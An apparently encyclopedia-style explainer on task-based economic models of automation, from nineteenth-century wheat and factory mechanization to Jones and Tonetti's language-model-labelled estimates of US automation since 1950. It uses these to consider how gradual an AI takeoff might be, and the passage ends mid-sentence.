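# Task-based models of automation, from nineteenth-century mechanization to gradual AI takeoff

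## What is a task-based model of growth?

A task-based model of growth represents production as many tasks, each done by either people or machines, and shows how output changes as machines take over more of them. Simpler growth models use a fixed formula to combine a single quantity of labour with a single quantity of capital. Capital means anything durable that someone owns and uses for production, such as machines, buildings, draught animals or software. In a task-based model, the formula changes whenever a task moves between people and machines. Economists built these models with industrial machinery in mind, and since the late 2010s some have applied the same equations to artificial intelligence (AI).

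### Wheat, task by task

In a task-based model, a task is a step needed to produce something, which a person or a machine could in principle do. Wheat is a good first example because economic historians have already divided its production into tasks. *Productivity Growth in Grain Production in the United States, 1840–60 and 1900–10* (Parker and Klein, 1966) lists nine: ploughing, sowing and harrowing before the harvest; reaping, raking, binding and shocking (standing the sheaves upright in the field) during it; and threshing and winnowing afterwards, to separate the grain from the straw and chaff.

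Around 1820, an American farmer ploughed with a walking plough, harrowed with a bundle of brush, sowed by hand, reaped with a sickle and threshed with a flail. Historical Statistics of the United States (2006) puts the labour at 50 to 60 hours for an acre yielding 20 bushels. Machines took over these tasks at different times, partly because the tasks posed different engineering problems. A plough or harrow had to suit the soil, which was hard on the prairies. A reaper had to cut and gather standing stalks while it moved across the field. A threshing machine could stay in one place, but its designers had to replace the beating of the flail with a stripping motion. Manufacturers began to sell mechanical reapers after 1845. Parker and Klein note that in humid regions there was still no satisfactory mechanical way to protect and dry the crop between reaping and threshing by about 1910. The source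 of power also changed, from horses to steam engines to tractors, according to History News Network.

The textbook *Farm Machinery and Equipment* reports that an acre of wheat took 55.7 hours of labour in 1830, 8.8 hours in 1896 with a horse-drawn seed drill and binder, and 3.3 hours in 1930 with a tractor pulling the drill and a combine, which reaps and threshes in one pass. People kept doing some of the work throughout. On one farm described in The Western Producer's *Threshers to combines*, the old harvest team had eight men hauling and pitching bundles, one man running the thresher, a cook, a helper and 12 horses, while the combine still needed two men.

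Mechanization is the use of powered machines for physical work, whether or not a person still guides them. Automation is the switch of a task from labour to capital, which here includes software and AI. A tractor mechanizes ploughing, but if pulling the plough and steering count as separate tasks, it automates only the pulling. Satellite guidance automates the steering decades later. How much of farming is automated therefore depends on how finely one divides the work into tasks. Jobs are broader units than tasks. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, give the example of a taxi driver, who drives, makes commitments to passengers and collects fees. A self-driving car automates only the driving, but the driver may lose the whole job.

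### The vocabulary

The automated share, β, is the fraction of all tasks that capital does. If machines did three of the nine wheat tasks and people did the other six, β would be one third. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates a similar share for the whole US private business sector in 1950. The automation rate, x, is the fraction of the tasks still done by labour that passes to capital in a year, or (dβ/dt)/(1 − β). If β is one third and x is 2 per cent, capital takes over 2 per cent of the remaining two thirds in the next year, or about 1.3 per cent of all tasks. If x never changes, β approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it. Jones and Tonetti estimate that x has been roughly 2 per cent in the US since 1950, though they got their task counts by querying ChatGPT and call the measurement "heroic".

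How much a given β matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Precisely, σ is the percentage by which producers raise their use of one task relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 per cent. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. For example, in an economy with σ = ½ and only two tasks, reaping (R) and threshing (T), output is 1/(1/R + 1/T). If R and T are both 10, output is 5. Even an infinitely fast reaper would raise output only to 10, because the amount of threshing has not changed. Threshing is then a bottleneck, or weak link, meaning an essential task whose slow improvement limits total output.

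The capital share is the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital, and the labour share is the rest, which goes to workers. In US private business, the capital share averaged 0.35 between 1950 and 2023.

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth that neither more capital nor more labour explains. To calculate it, economists subtract from output growth the growth of each input, weighted by its income share. For example, if output and capital both grow by 3 per cent and labour by 1 per cent, then with the shares just given TFP growth is 3 − 1.05 − 0.65 = 1.3 per cent. The wheat figures above are not TFP figures, because farmers bought binders and tractors to achieve the 94 per cent fall in hours per acre over a century, and a TFP calculation would subtract the contribution of that capital. Parker and Klein left capital out of their study because they judged the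 data on farm capital too uncertain to use.

Semi-endogenous growth comes from better technology produced by research with diminishing returns, so steady growth needs ever more research input. In their chapter on AI, Aghion and colleagues write the yearly addition to the stock of ideas A as S·A^φ, where S is the number of researchers and φ measures how much past ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. Without automation, the long-run growth rate of ideas is the growth rate of S divided by (1 − φ). If φ is −1, a research workforce growing by 2 per cent a year sustains 1 per cent yearly growth in ideas, but if the workforce stays the same size, growth fades towards zero.

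### Zeira's model

Nakamura and Zeira trace the task approach to a 1961 paper by Champernowne, who used tasks to explain where the economy-wide formula linking capital, labour and output comes from. Joseph Zeira turned the idea into a model of growth in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998). He argued that some countries stay so much richer than others because of innovations that save labour but require more capital. In his model, only highly productive countries adopt these innovations, and adoption widens their lead.

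The version most economists now meet is a simplified one, set out by Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter published in 2019. Output Y is a product of n tasks:

Y = A · X₁^a₁ · X₂^a₂ · … · Xₙ^aₙ, where a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = 1.

A stands for general technology, and each exponent gives the weight of its task. One unit of labour produces one unit of a task that nobody has automated; once a task is automated, one unit of capital does the same. With a product of this kind (σ is exactly 1), firms spend a fixed fraction of their costs on each task whatever the prices are, so capital spreads over the automated tasks in proportion to their weights, and labour over the others. Collecting terms leaves, apart from a constant,

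Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α),

where K is all capital, L is all labour and α is the sum of the exponents of the automated tasks.

Suppose that in wheat farming the work before harvest has weight 0.3, the harvest 0.4 and threshing 0.3 (the numbers are invented). When a machine takes over threshing, output becomes A·K^0.3·L^0.7. When machines take over the harvest as well, it becomes A·K^0.7·L^0.3. Automation therefore raises the exponent on capital and lowers the exponent on labour, rather than raising A. Since the exponent on capital, α, is also capital's share of income in this model, automation shifts that share from workers to owners of capital.

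Automation also raises long-run growth. If people invest a constant fraction of output, capital eventually grows as fast as output, and output per worker grows at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of A. Better technology raises output, part of the extra output becomes new machines, and those machines raise output again. This feedback is stronger when α is larger. If g is 1 per cent, raising α from 0.3 to 0.7 increases growth from 1.4 to 3.3 per cent a year.

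This prediction did not hold in the twentieth century. Americans automated a great deal of work, yet growth and the capital share stayed roughly stable for most of the century. Zeira, writing with Nakamura, concedes that the labour share's fall to zero in the long run is a shortcoming of his 1998 model. They add that the original model implies no TFP growth, which the simplified version includes by letting A grow.

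### Two repairs

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed one solution in a series of papers beginning in 2016. In their model, as Aghion and colleagues describe it, research can either automate an existing task or discover a new one. If new tasks for people appear as quickly as machines take over old ones, the automated share of tasks stays constant, and the capital share and the growth rate can also stay constant.

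Economists still disagree about how to model new tasks, and the choice is linked to σ. Nakamura and Zeira let the list of tasks grow without end, and show that firms will take up every new task only if σ is above 1. They note that Acemoglu and Restrepo instead have old tasks disappear as new ones arrive. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, where adding an essential task can easily lower output because it can hold up all the others. They therefore keep the list fixed. In their account, "till the soil" has always been a task, but the method has changed from working by hand to using an ox and plough, and then a GPS-guided tractor. Both approaches can describe the same history, but they give different reasons why wages survive automation. In the first, people keep finding new things to do, while in the second, the tasks left for them are scarce and everything else depends on those tasks.

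Aghion and colleagues took this second route. They kept Zeira's tasks and replaced the product with a formula in which σ is below 1:

Y = A · [β·(K/β)^r + (1 − β)·(L/(1 − β))^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Each automated task gets K/β of capital, and each of the other tasks gets L/(1 − β) of labour. A rise in β therefore spreads the same capital over more tasks and concentrates the same workers on fewer. When σ is below 1, the effect is as if workers had become more productive and capital less productive.

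The capital share no longer has to rise. Automating more tasks pushes it up, as in Zeira's model. But as machines accumulate, what they make gets cheaper, people do not buy proportionately more of it, and its share of spending falls. William Baumol described a similar pattern in 1967, now known as cost disease, in which sectors with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy while slow ones expand. Suppose σ and β are both ½ and K/L is 2, which gives a capital share of one third. Doubling capital per worker with β fixed lowers the share to one fifth, and β has to rise to about 59 per cent to bring it back to one third. A long period of automation with a stable capital share is therefore possible, but the model does not guarantee it, and whether growth also speeds up depends on further conditions.

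### AI as the next phase

A steam-driven thresher and a computer program enter these equations in the same way, by raising β. Aghion and colleagues therefore model AI as the latest form of a process at least 200 years old, which runs from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to semiconductors. They suggest that self-driving cars may be a natural progression from autopilots and computer-controlled engines, and AI radiology from MRI machines. If AI continues this process, they say, modellers can use two centuries of data to constrain their assumptions about its effects, which could otherwise be almost anything.

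It is still an assumption, and they qualify it with "perhaps". Until recently, they note, automation mostly affected routine or low-skilled tasks, whereas AI may take over non-routine work by highly skilled people, including parts of scientific research. Jones, one of the three, has since given more weight to this difference. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* calls AI "in some sense" simply the latest general purpose technology, after electricity, semiconductors and the internet, but allows that a case can be made that this time is different because intelligence itself is being automated. Jones and Tonetti simulate both a continuation of the historical pattern and a break with it.

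Three more terms are specific to the debate about AI. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it, so doubling both the number of chips and the efficiency of the algorithms quadruples effective compute. Explosive growth means growth of world output above 30 per cent a year, which doubles output in under three years. In some models, the term has a stricter meaning, which is that output becomes infinite in finite time. AI takeoff is the transition from AI that can do a modest share of human work to AI that can do all of it and more.

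People use the history of mechanization to judge the speed of an AI takeoff because it provides a long record of machines taking over human work task by task, with measurements of hours, prices and output. If AI follows the same course, we can make a first estimate of how gradual the takeoff would be from how fast earlier machines spread and how much the tasks left to people slowed growth.

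## When does automating more tasks make growth accelerate?

In the simplified version of Zeira's model, Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α), automation speeds up long-run growth by raising α. With a labour force of constant size, output grows at g + α·g_K, where g is the growth rate of general technology A and g_K is the growth rate of capital. Suppose that people invest a constant fraction of output. If output grows faster than capital for a while, investment becomes larger relative to the existing stock of machines, and capital growth speeds up. If output lags behind, capital growth slows down. The two rates therefore converge, and setting them equal gives g_Y = g + α·g_Y, or

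g_Y = g/(1 − α).

If g is 1.3 per cent, growth is about 2 per cent a year when α is one third, 2.6 per cent when it is one half and 13 per cent when it is 0.9. At 13 per cent, output doubles in less than six years. Because α is also the capital share in this model, capital owners would then receive 90 per cent of all income. Two centuries of automation should have raised both growth and the capital share substantially.

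Growth and the capital share stayed roughly stable for most of the twentieth century, a pattern the economist Nicholas Kaldor had already noted in 1961. The capital share has risen more recently. Jones and Tonetti report that it was 42 per cent for US private business in 2023, compared with an average of 35 per cent since 1950. According to Zeira's formula, that increase should raise growth from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent. Aghion and colleagues instead describe the recent American experience as a high capital share with relatively slow growth.

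The model's most likely fault is its assumption that σ equals 1. This fixes each task's share of spending, so every newly automated task permanently raises capital's share of income. Slower progress in general technology (a lower g) could have hidden the acceleration by keeping growth near 2 per cent as α rose, but it would not have stopped the capital share from climbing. It is also hard to believe that machines took over very little work, since the labour needed for an acre of wheat fell by 94 per cent in a century.

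### The same workers on fewer tasks

With σ below 1, automation changes growth through a different channel. Collecting the terms in β turns the formula that Aghion and colleagues use into

Y = A · [(B·K)^r + (C·L)^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ,

where B = (1/β)^(1/(1−σ)) and C = (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1−σ)).

B multiplies capital and C multiplies labour, so a rise in C has the same effect on output as a larger workforce. If σ is ½ and the automated share β rises from 50 to 75 per cent, C goes from 4 to 16 and B from 4 to about 1.8. Each worker has in effect become four times as productive, and each machine less than half as productive, because the same workers now share half as many tasks while the same machines cover 50 per cent more. Aghion and colleagues call this surprising, because one might expect automation to raise the productivity of capital rather than labour.

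Automating a task raises output only if capital is plentiful enough. If one unit of capital does the same amount of work as one unit of labour, each automated task must receive more capital than each remaining task receives labour (K/β > L/(1 − β)). Automation then raises output because it moves a task from the scarce input to the abundant one.

The growth rate of C follows directly. The automation rate x is the rate at which the remaining tasks, 1 − β, shrink, so C grows at

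x/(1 − σ).

This rate has two parts. The number of workers per remaining task grows at x, because the same people are covering fewer tasks. There are also fewer scarce tasks holding back production, which adds x·σ/(1 − σ). The second part disappears as σ approaches zero. At σ = 0, output equals the output of the scarcest task, so having fewer scarce tasks does not help as long as one remains.

Jones and Tonetti put x at 1.7 per cent a year for US private business since 1950 and set σ at 0.3. Workers per task then grow at 1.7 per cent a year, the shrinking number of slow tasks adds 0.7 percentage points, and C grows at about 2.4 per cent. This is close to the actual growth of labour-augmenting productivity (the combined effect of everything that works like a larger workforce), which they find was 2.3 per cent a year. The match depends on σ, which is uncertain. With the same automation rate,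 C would grow at 1.9 per cent if σ were 0.1 and at 3.4 per cent if it were 0.5. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 partly because it is the figure given in a survey of earlier estimates of substitution between capital and labour. Recent studies they cite give figures between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat all such estimates as upper limits on σ, because firms in the data can also respond to prices by automating more tasks.

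Output grows more slowly than x/(1 − σ) at first, because spreading capital over more tasks offsets part of the gain. B falls at (1 − β)/β times the rate at which C rises. The table shows what the formula gives at different stages of automation if x is 1.7 per cent, σ is 0.3, the capital share is 35 per cent, machines do not improve and capital grows as fast as output.

| Automated share β | Growth of C, % a year | Growth of B, % a year | Growth of output, % a year |
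|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | −2.4 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 2.4 | −0.6 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 2.4 | −0.3 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 2.4 | 0.0 | 2.4 |

When machines do half of the tasks, automating more tasks spreads the machines much more thinly, which holds down output. When they do nearly all of the tasks, a further rise in β barely thins them out, and automation works almost entirely by making labour more productive. A constant automation rate can therefore speed growth up for a time, but the growth rate levels off at x/(1 − σ).

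### Faster automation and rising automation

If x doubles to 3.4 per cent and stays there, long-run growth also doubles, from 2.4 to 4.9 per cent a year, and then stays constant. Growth keeps accelerating only if x keeps rising. If x doubled every 20 years, for example, x/(1 − σ) would reach 9.7 per cent after 40 years.

This differs from Zeira's model, in which a larger automated share is enough to raise growth. With σ below 1, an economy can go from 50 to 99 per cent automated at a constant x and end up growing at 2.4 per cent. At a constant x, machines also take over fewer tasks each year. If x is 1.7 per cent, they take over 0.85 per cent of all tasks in a year when half are left, but only 0.17 per cent when a tenth are left. Automating the same number of tasks every year would require x to rise, and so can make growth accelerate.

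Investment also sets a limit. In the long run, capital has to grow as fast as C·L, and if people invest a fixed fraction of output, faster growth leaves less capital for each unit of output. Automated tasks then cost more and take a larger share of income. Aghion and colleagues, crediting Restrepo, note that the capital share rises to 100 per cent if the automation rate is high enough relative to investment.

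Their formula for the long-run capital share shows how near this limit could be. Suppose 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, machines do not improve, and the investment rate makes the capital share settle at 35 per cent when x is 1.7 per cent. Doubling x then raises the capital share to about 68 per cent. If x goes above roughly 4.7 per cent, labour's share falls towards zero and growth cannot exceed about 6.6 per cent a year, however quickly people automate the remaining tasks. More investment or better machines would raise this ceiling, and a different rate of wear would change it. A rising x can therefore accelerate growth for long only if the supply of machines keeps up.

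Once capital does every task, growth can accelerate without a rising x, although a constant x never leads to complete automation. Output is then A·K, and growth is g + s·A minus the rate at which capital wears out, where s is the fraction of output invested. Every improvement in A therefore raises the growth rate.

### Why was growth steady for so long?

The simplest explanation is that people automated a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that begins with no automated tasks and then automates at a constant rate, chosen so that C grows by 2 per cent a year. Growth becomes steady, and the capital share rises from zero to about one third and stays there. Workers continue to earn about two thirds of income while doing a shrinking fraction of the tasks, because the tasks they still do are essential and expensive.

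The totals are stable even though there are large changes between industries. In the simulated economy, goods that machines already make, such as food, take up a shrinking share of spending because of Baumol's cost disease, while newly automated goods take their place. Agriculture and manufacturing have similarly declined as shares of many real economies. Jones and Tonetti's roughly stable estimates of x since 1950 also fit the explanation.

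Its weakness is that automation has to be the only kind of technical progress. Aghion and colleagues consider this too extreme because machines themselves also improve, as when farmers replaced the plough with the tractor and later added satellite guidance. If general technology A improves as well and x stays constant, long-run growth is still steady, at g + x/(1 − σ), but capital becomes so productive that its share of income falls towards zero. To hold the share constant, automation has to accelerate: x must equal β·(1 − σ) times the growth rate of capital per worker, and therefore has to rise as β rises. In another simulation, Aghion and colleagues let A grow by 2 per cent a year and keep the capital share constant in this way for 150 years. Growth rises at an increasing rate throughout. Neither this version nor the one with constant x matches the twentieth-century record of growth and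 capital shares.

If AI raised x in an economy where automation is the only source of progress, growth would rise to a new steady rate and the capital share would also rise. After a one-off jump in x, growth would appear to accelerate for some years while capital caught up.

### Better machines as a counterweight

Improvements that make machines, but not people, more productive can avoid this problem. With σ below 1, better machines lower the capital share for the same reason that more machines do, while automation raises it. If machines improve at the same rate as automation spreads them more thinly across tasks, the two effects cancel, and output grows at x/(1 − σ) with a constant capital share. In the table above, this would require machines to improve by 2.4 per cent a year when half of the tasks are automated, but by only 0.3 per cent when 90 per cent are.

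Aghion and colleagues mention this case but doubt that an exact balance would arise by chance. Benjamin Jones, one of the three, later developed the idea with Liu in a 2024 paper. According to Charles Jones and Tonetti's summary, the paper shows that balanced growth can occur even when automation is far from complete, with automation pushing the capital share up and better machines pushing it down. The paper also treats automation as a result of innovation instead of assuming its path.

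Computers provide some evidence that better machines lower capital's share. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US private business income paid to owners of computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent, even as computing power grew enormously. Prices fell faster than use expanded, as one would expect with σ below 1. But computers earn only a small share of income, and the evidence on machines in general is mixed. Benjamin Jones and Liu estimate that the average productivity of capital at its tasks in American manufacturing has hardly grown since 1960, though they assume that better machines and automation are the only sources of productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti, who allow for other sources, find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people across the sectors they examine.

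The balance may also have been intermittent. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that alternates between 30 years of automation at a constant x and 30 years without any, while A improves by 0.4 per cent a year. The capital share rises during the periods of automation and falls during the others, and at one point the economy has a high capital share and low growth, like the United States in recent years. But they chose the numbers to produce this result and say that other choices give a wide range of outcomes. The simulation shows that the model is compatible with the historical record, but not that automation actually came in such bursts.

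In this account, growth is faster if AI raises x, but the effect on the capital share depends on how fast machines improve. Doubling x at a given β doubles the rate at which capital thins out, so machines would have to improve twice as fast to keep the share constant. AI might also speed up that improvement by making computing and software better. If machines improved even faster than that, the extra improvement would not raise long-run growth, because the tasks left to people would limit output. It would mostly make machine-made output cheaper and lower the capital share. Long-run growth would accelerate only if machines took over the remaining tasks more quickly.

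### New tasks for people

So far, the list of tasks has been fixed. New tasks for people can offset automation and so keep growth and the capital share steady. Suppose that there are 100 tasks, machines do 60 of them and x is 2 per cent, so machines take over 0.8 of the remaining 40 tasks in a year. If 0.8 of a new task for people appears in the same year and replaces an equal amount of old, automated work, machines still do 60 tasks out of 100.

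Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, argue that market forces push automation and the creation of new tasks towards the same pace. Automation lowers the cost of producing with labour. That makes further automation less profitable and new uses of labour more profitable, so researchers and firms shift towards creating tasks for people. If the creation of new tasks outpaces automation, labour becomes more expensive and the incentive to automate returns. They find a stable growth path on which both kinds of innovation continue together, unless capital is so cheap relative to wages in the long run that machines eventually do everything.

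In a research brief with the same title, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) explain the incentive in terms of wages. Automation tends to raise productivity more than wages, so labour's share of income falls and a firm that invents a new use for workers can hire them relatively cheaply. They add that this force may not be strong enough, and that the adjustment can be painful. When they extend the model to workers with different skills, inequality increases both when automation speeds up and when new tasks arrive faster.

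An apparently new task may also be a new method for an old one, as in Jones and Tonetti's account. A historian who counts "programming a harvester" as a new task will conclude that labour has gained a task, while one who counts it as part of harvesting will see a single task that machines have partly taken over. The choice affects any estimate of x, because the first historian has to subtract new tasks from automation to find the change in β.

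If AI raised x in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the automated share would rise at first and labour's share of income would fall. Cheaper labour would then encourage firms to invent tasks for people and discourage them from automating more, so the economy could settle down again and growth could stop accelerating. This depends on people starting out better than machines at the new tasks, and how long it takes depends on how quickly firms can find those tasks. If AI systems could do each new task as soon as someone invented it, new tasks would no longer bring work back to people, and the automated share would keep rising.

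## What share of work has been automated since the eighteenth century?

The share depends on how one counts tasks. In the most modern American factories of the 1890s, steam or water power drove about half of the operations. Workers spent about 83 per cent less time on an operation than craftsmen had spent doing it by hand. Yet every operation that historians can compare still took some human labour. One could therefore call this work half automated, five-sixths automated or not automated at all.

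Any figure also depends on the list of tasks. A list drawn up in 1700 would be full of spinning, reaping and threshing, which machines now do in rich countries. A list drawn up today would also include newer tasks that people still largely do, such as maintaining servers, so its automated share would be lower.

The automated share also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose a farm worker threshes for 40 days a year and sows for one. A machine that does all the threshing automates half of the worker's tasks but 98 per cent of the working time. If tasks are instead weighted by the hours people work after the machine arrives, the automated share is zero, because people no longer spend any hours threshing.

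### American factories in the 1890s

In 1894, the US Congress asked the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll D. Wright, to find out how machinery had affected labour and the cost of production. Congress wanted the information recorded before the men who knew the old methods died out. Wright's staff published *Hand and Machine Labor* in 1899, in two volumes of almost 1,600 pages. It covers 672 narrowly defined products, 626 of them manufactured goods.

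For each product, the staff compared one establishment that used traditional methods with one that used machines. They listed every operation in both, with its tools, power source, workers and time taken, and noted which operations did the same work. They also tried to find factory goods that were no worse than the handmade ones. For about three quarters of the products, they had to take the hand methods from older records, in one case from 1813.

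Wright regretted that "no aggregation can be made" from so much detail. The economic historians Jeremy Atack, Robert Margo and Paul Rhode have since digitized the data. In *“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (2019), they follow individual tasks from the workshop to the factory. A shoemaker needed 72 tasks to make men's laced shoes, while a factory needed 173, of which 80 used steam power. The shoemaker spent almost an hour carving a pair of wooden forms for each customer's feet. The factory bought standard forms instead, but it needed people to fire the steam engine and maintain the machines.

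Across 610 products, steam or water power drove an average of 3 per cent of hand tasks and 48 per cent of factory tasks. Each product counts equally in these averages, whether it took 173 tasks, like shoes, or 16, like garden rakes. Weighting tasks by the time they took raises the factory figure only to 52 per cent. A third of the factory tasks were new, with no corresponding hand task. Power drove 37 per cent of these new tasks. Many of them were short, so together they took up only 16 per cent of working time. Roughly a third of the new tasks involved running the engines, supervising the work, or inspecting and packing the goods.

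Leaving out new operations makes the factories look more mechanized. *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022) compares 4,405 operations that occurred under both methods, counting some groups of smaller steps as one operation. Steam or water power drove 55.2 per cent of these operations in the factories. Including the new operations lowers the share to 47.5 per cent.

An operation counts as mechanized here if steam or water power played any part in it. Trimming surplus leather off a shoe counts, even though a worker had to turn each shoe rapidly against a revolving blade and could easily ruin it. If "automated" means that a task needs no worker, the share for these 4,405 operations is zero, because the comparison uses the ratio of labour times and so can only include operations that still took some labour.

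These figures do not describe American industry as a whole, because the products are not a random sample and Wright's staff looked for the most modern factories. Atack and colleagues calculate that labour productivity in manufacturing would have had to grow by about 1.8 per cent a year throughout the nineteenth century to produce the gap they find. Their rough estimate of actual growth is 1.5 per cent, which suggests that the factories in the study were somewhat ahead of the average.

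Counting factories that had powered machinery, instead of operations that used power, overstates how much work was mechanized. Atack and colleagues estimate that establishments with powered machinery made about 94 per cent of US manufacturing output by value in 1904. Yet even in the most modern factories, about half of the operations used no power. The study also leaves out shops, offices and households, so it cannot give a share for the whole economy.

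### How much of the time saved came from powered machinery?

On average, the matched operations took 17.2 per cent as much labour in the factory as by hand. To measure how much of this saving came from powered machinery, Atack and colleagues compared powered and unpowered operations within the same product. Their estimates imply that a typical factory operation took about 30 per cent of the hand time without power and about 11 per cent with power. Powered machinery then accounts for 32.5 per cent of the average gap between hand and factory, measured in logarithms so that successive percentage savings add up.

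This estimate may be too high, because owners probably introduced steam first where they expected to save the most time. Atack and colleagues therefore gave an expert in the history of technology only the verbs from the job descriptions, such as cutting, sewing, overseeing and finishing. The expert sorted them by whether machines could have done such work anywhere by the end of the century. Using only the differences in power use that this sorting predicts, they estimate that powered machinery accounts for 23.5 per cent of the gap. This second estimate is imprecise, and its difference from the first could be due to chance.

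Factories also divided up the work more finely. The median number of tasks per worker was two in hand production and one in the factories, and this greater division of labour accounts for about 16 per cent of the gap in labour time. That figure is a correlation, and the effects of steam power and the division of labour are hard to separate because steam power itself encouraged owners to divide up the work. Still, a fall in labour time is a poor measure of the automated share, since changes other than automation can contribute to it. Some of the 94 per cent fall in hours for an acre of wheat may have come from better organization, seed or land.

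### US business since 1950

For the period since 1950, Jones and Tonetti used a language model to do work similar to that of Wright's staff. They had considered hiring research assistants to read the literature on each industry, but thought keeping their judgements consistent would be a major undertaking. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes a report, to list 100 to 150 tasks that were essential to a sector and already existed in 1950. They then asked how far firms had automated each task at intervals of about a decade, allowing partial answers such as 35 per cent. The automated share, β, is the simple average of these answers.

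For US private business as a whole, the automated share of tasks, β, was 0.33 in 1950, 0.55 in 1975, 0.72 in 2000 and 0.81 in 2023. The automation rate, x, is the rate at which the share of tasks left to people falls. That share fell from 67 to 19 per cent in 73 years, so x averaged ln(67/19)/73, or about 1.7 per cent a year. The table below gives the rate for each period, calculated the same way.

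| Period | Automated share β, start to end | Automation rate x, % a year | Share of all tasks automated each year, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1975 | 33% to 55% | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 1975–2000 | 55% to 72% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 2000–2023 | 72% to 81% | 1.7 | 0.4 |

The rate hardly changed, although the number of tasks passing to machines each year fell by more than half.

Automation has varied widely between industries. In recent years, machines did more than 85 per cent of the tasks in making computers and electronics, but only about half in retail. Since 1987, the automation rate has averaged 4.2 per cent a year in computers, 2.4 per cent in motor vehicles and 1.6 per cent in retail.

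### How reliable are the labels?

Jones and Tonetti do not yet give margins of error, but they plan to refine their instructions and repeat the exercise many times. In their slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they also mention Google's Gemini as a check, but do not report how closely the two models agree. Repetition would show whether a model is consistent, but it could still give the same wrong figure for factory inspection in 1957 every time. Comparing a sample of the labels with industry records would be a better test. The instructions require the model to list its sources, which makes this comparison easier.

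The published instructions for motor vehicles could also cause errors. The request for a task list defines automation as work "performed without human involvement", but the later request for labels does not repeat the definition, which leaves the scoring of a machine with an operator up to the model. The instructions also ask what fraction of "farms" had automated each task in car production, which looks like a leftover from the agriculture version. The instruction not to neglect tasks that are now fully mechanized prevents the model from omitting work that people no longer do, but it may also raise the automated share.

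Small errors in β can greatly change x when few tasks are left. If the true share in 2023 were 76 per cent instead of 81, the average rate since 1950 would be 1.4 per cent a year, and if it were 86 per cent, the rate would be 2.1. For the years since 2000 alone, the same errors would give rates of 0.7 and 3.0 per cent. The data therefore cannot show whether automation has recently sped up or slowed down. Conclusions about growth also depend on x. When Jones and Tonetti halve x in their own test, the minimum amount by which machines improve faster than people falls from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year.

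Jones and Tonetti weight all tasks equally. They argue that this is right in their framework because each task's importance is already part of its measured productivity. But equal weights make the result depend on how finely the list divides each kind of work. Suppose a list of 100 tasks counts "managing the factory", which people still do, as one task. Splitting it into ten tasks would lower the automated share in 2023 from 81 to 74 per cent, and x from 1.7 to 1.4 per cent.

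An even larger omission from Jones and Tonetti's fixed list is work that people do today but that did not exist in 1950, such as repairing computers or entering data into spreadsheets.

If a quarter of today's tasks were new since 1950 and machines did half of those new tasks, the automated share would be 73 per cent instead of 81, and x would be 1.3 per cent instead of 1.7. These proportions are hypothetical, but new operations did lower the mechanized share in the factories of the 1890s, by almost 8 percentage points. If machines do most of the new tasks today, the correction would be smaller or could even raise the automated share.

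### Physical and cognitive work since 1700

Estimates that go back to the eighteenth century are much rougher. Tom Davidson, who builds models of AI takeoff, has guessed that people may have automated over 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks done in 1700. If the share started at zero, this would mean an average automation rate of at least 0.5 per cent a year. His figure is close to Jones and Tonetti's 81 per cent for 2023, but theirs includes physical tasks and starts from the work of 1950. Some physical work was already automated in 1700, since oxen pulled ploughs and water wheels ground grain, and both are capital.

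Whether Davidson's guess is plausible depends on what counts as cognitive. Someone spinning by hand supplied the movement and continuously judged how thick the thread was. Spinning machines made much of that judgement unnecessary. If the judgement counts as a cognitive task, people have been automating cognitive work since the eighteenth century, but if it was part of manual work, most of the automation of cognitive tasks came much later.

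The economist Jakub Growiec and his co-authors separate these two parts of a job in their growth accounting. They use "hardware" for whatever performs a physical action, whether muscle or machine, and "software" for whatever supplies the instructions, whether a human mind or computer code. The leather trimmer of the 1890s replaced muscle with steam, but the worker still guided the shoe, so machines had taken over much of the task's hardware and little of its software. A single figure for the share of work automated does not show this difference. An economy could mechanize almost all of its physical work while people still did most of the guiding and deciding.

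Patents provide some evidence of when inventors turned to cognitive work. In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe the tasks of each US census occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010. They compared these descriptions with the text of patents from the same period, and counted a task as exposed to a new technology if its description was similar to the patent text. Unlike Jones and Tonetti's method, theirs updates the task lists every decade, so it can include new tasks as they appear. Before 1980, inventions mostly resembled manual tasks. Later inventions became more similar to cognitive tasks, partly because of breakthroughs in computers and electronics. Tasks that involve dealing with other people had little exposure throughout.

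This measure cannot show what share of work was automated, because an invention that resembles a task may replace the worker or help them. Liu and colleagues therefore examine how employment changed afterwards. Employment tended to fall in both early and late periods when inventions resembled an occupation's manual tasks, but when they resembled its cognitive tasks, it tended to rise before the computer era and to fall only after the 1960s. Occupations also did better when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could spend more time on the others. The method is limited because inventors do not patent everything and because it, too, relies on a language model to reconstruct what people did at work, in this case as far back as 1850.

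Davidson's guess fits the patents most easily if many of his cognitive tasks were closely tied to physical work, as the spinner's judgement was. The patents suggest that machines have been replacing people on a large scale in more narrowly cognitive work, such as calculating or keeping records, for only about half a century. That is a much shorter record for judging AI than the two centuries of mechanization.

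## When does it pay to replace a worker with a machine?

It pays to automate a task when a machine does it more cheaply than a worker. Jones and Tonetti write this condition as

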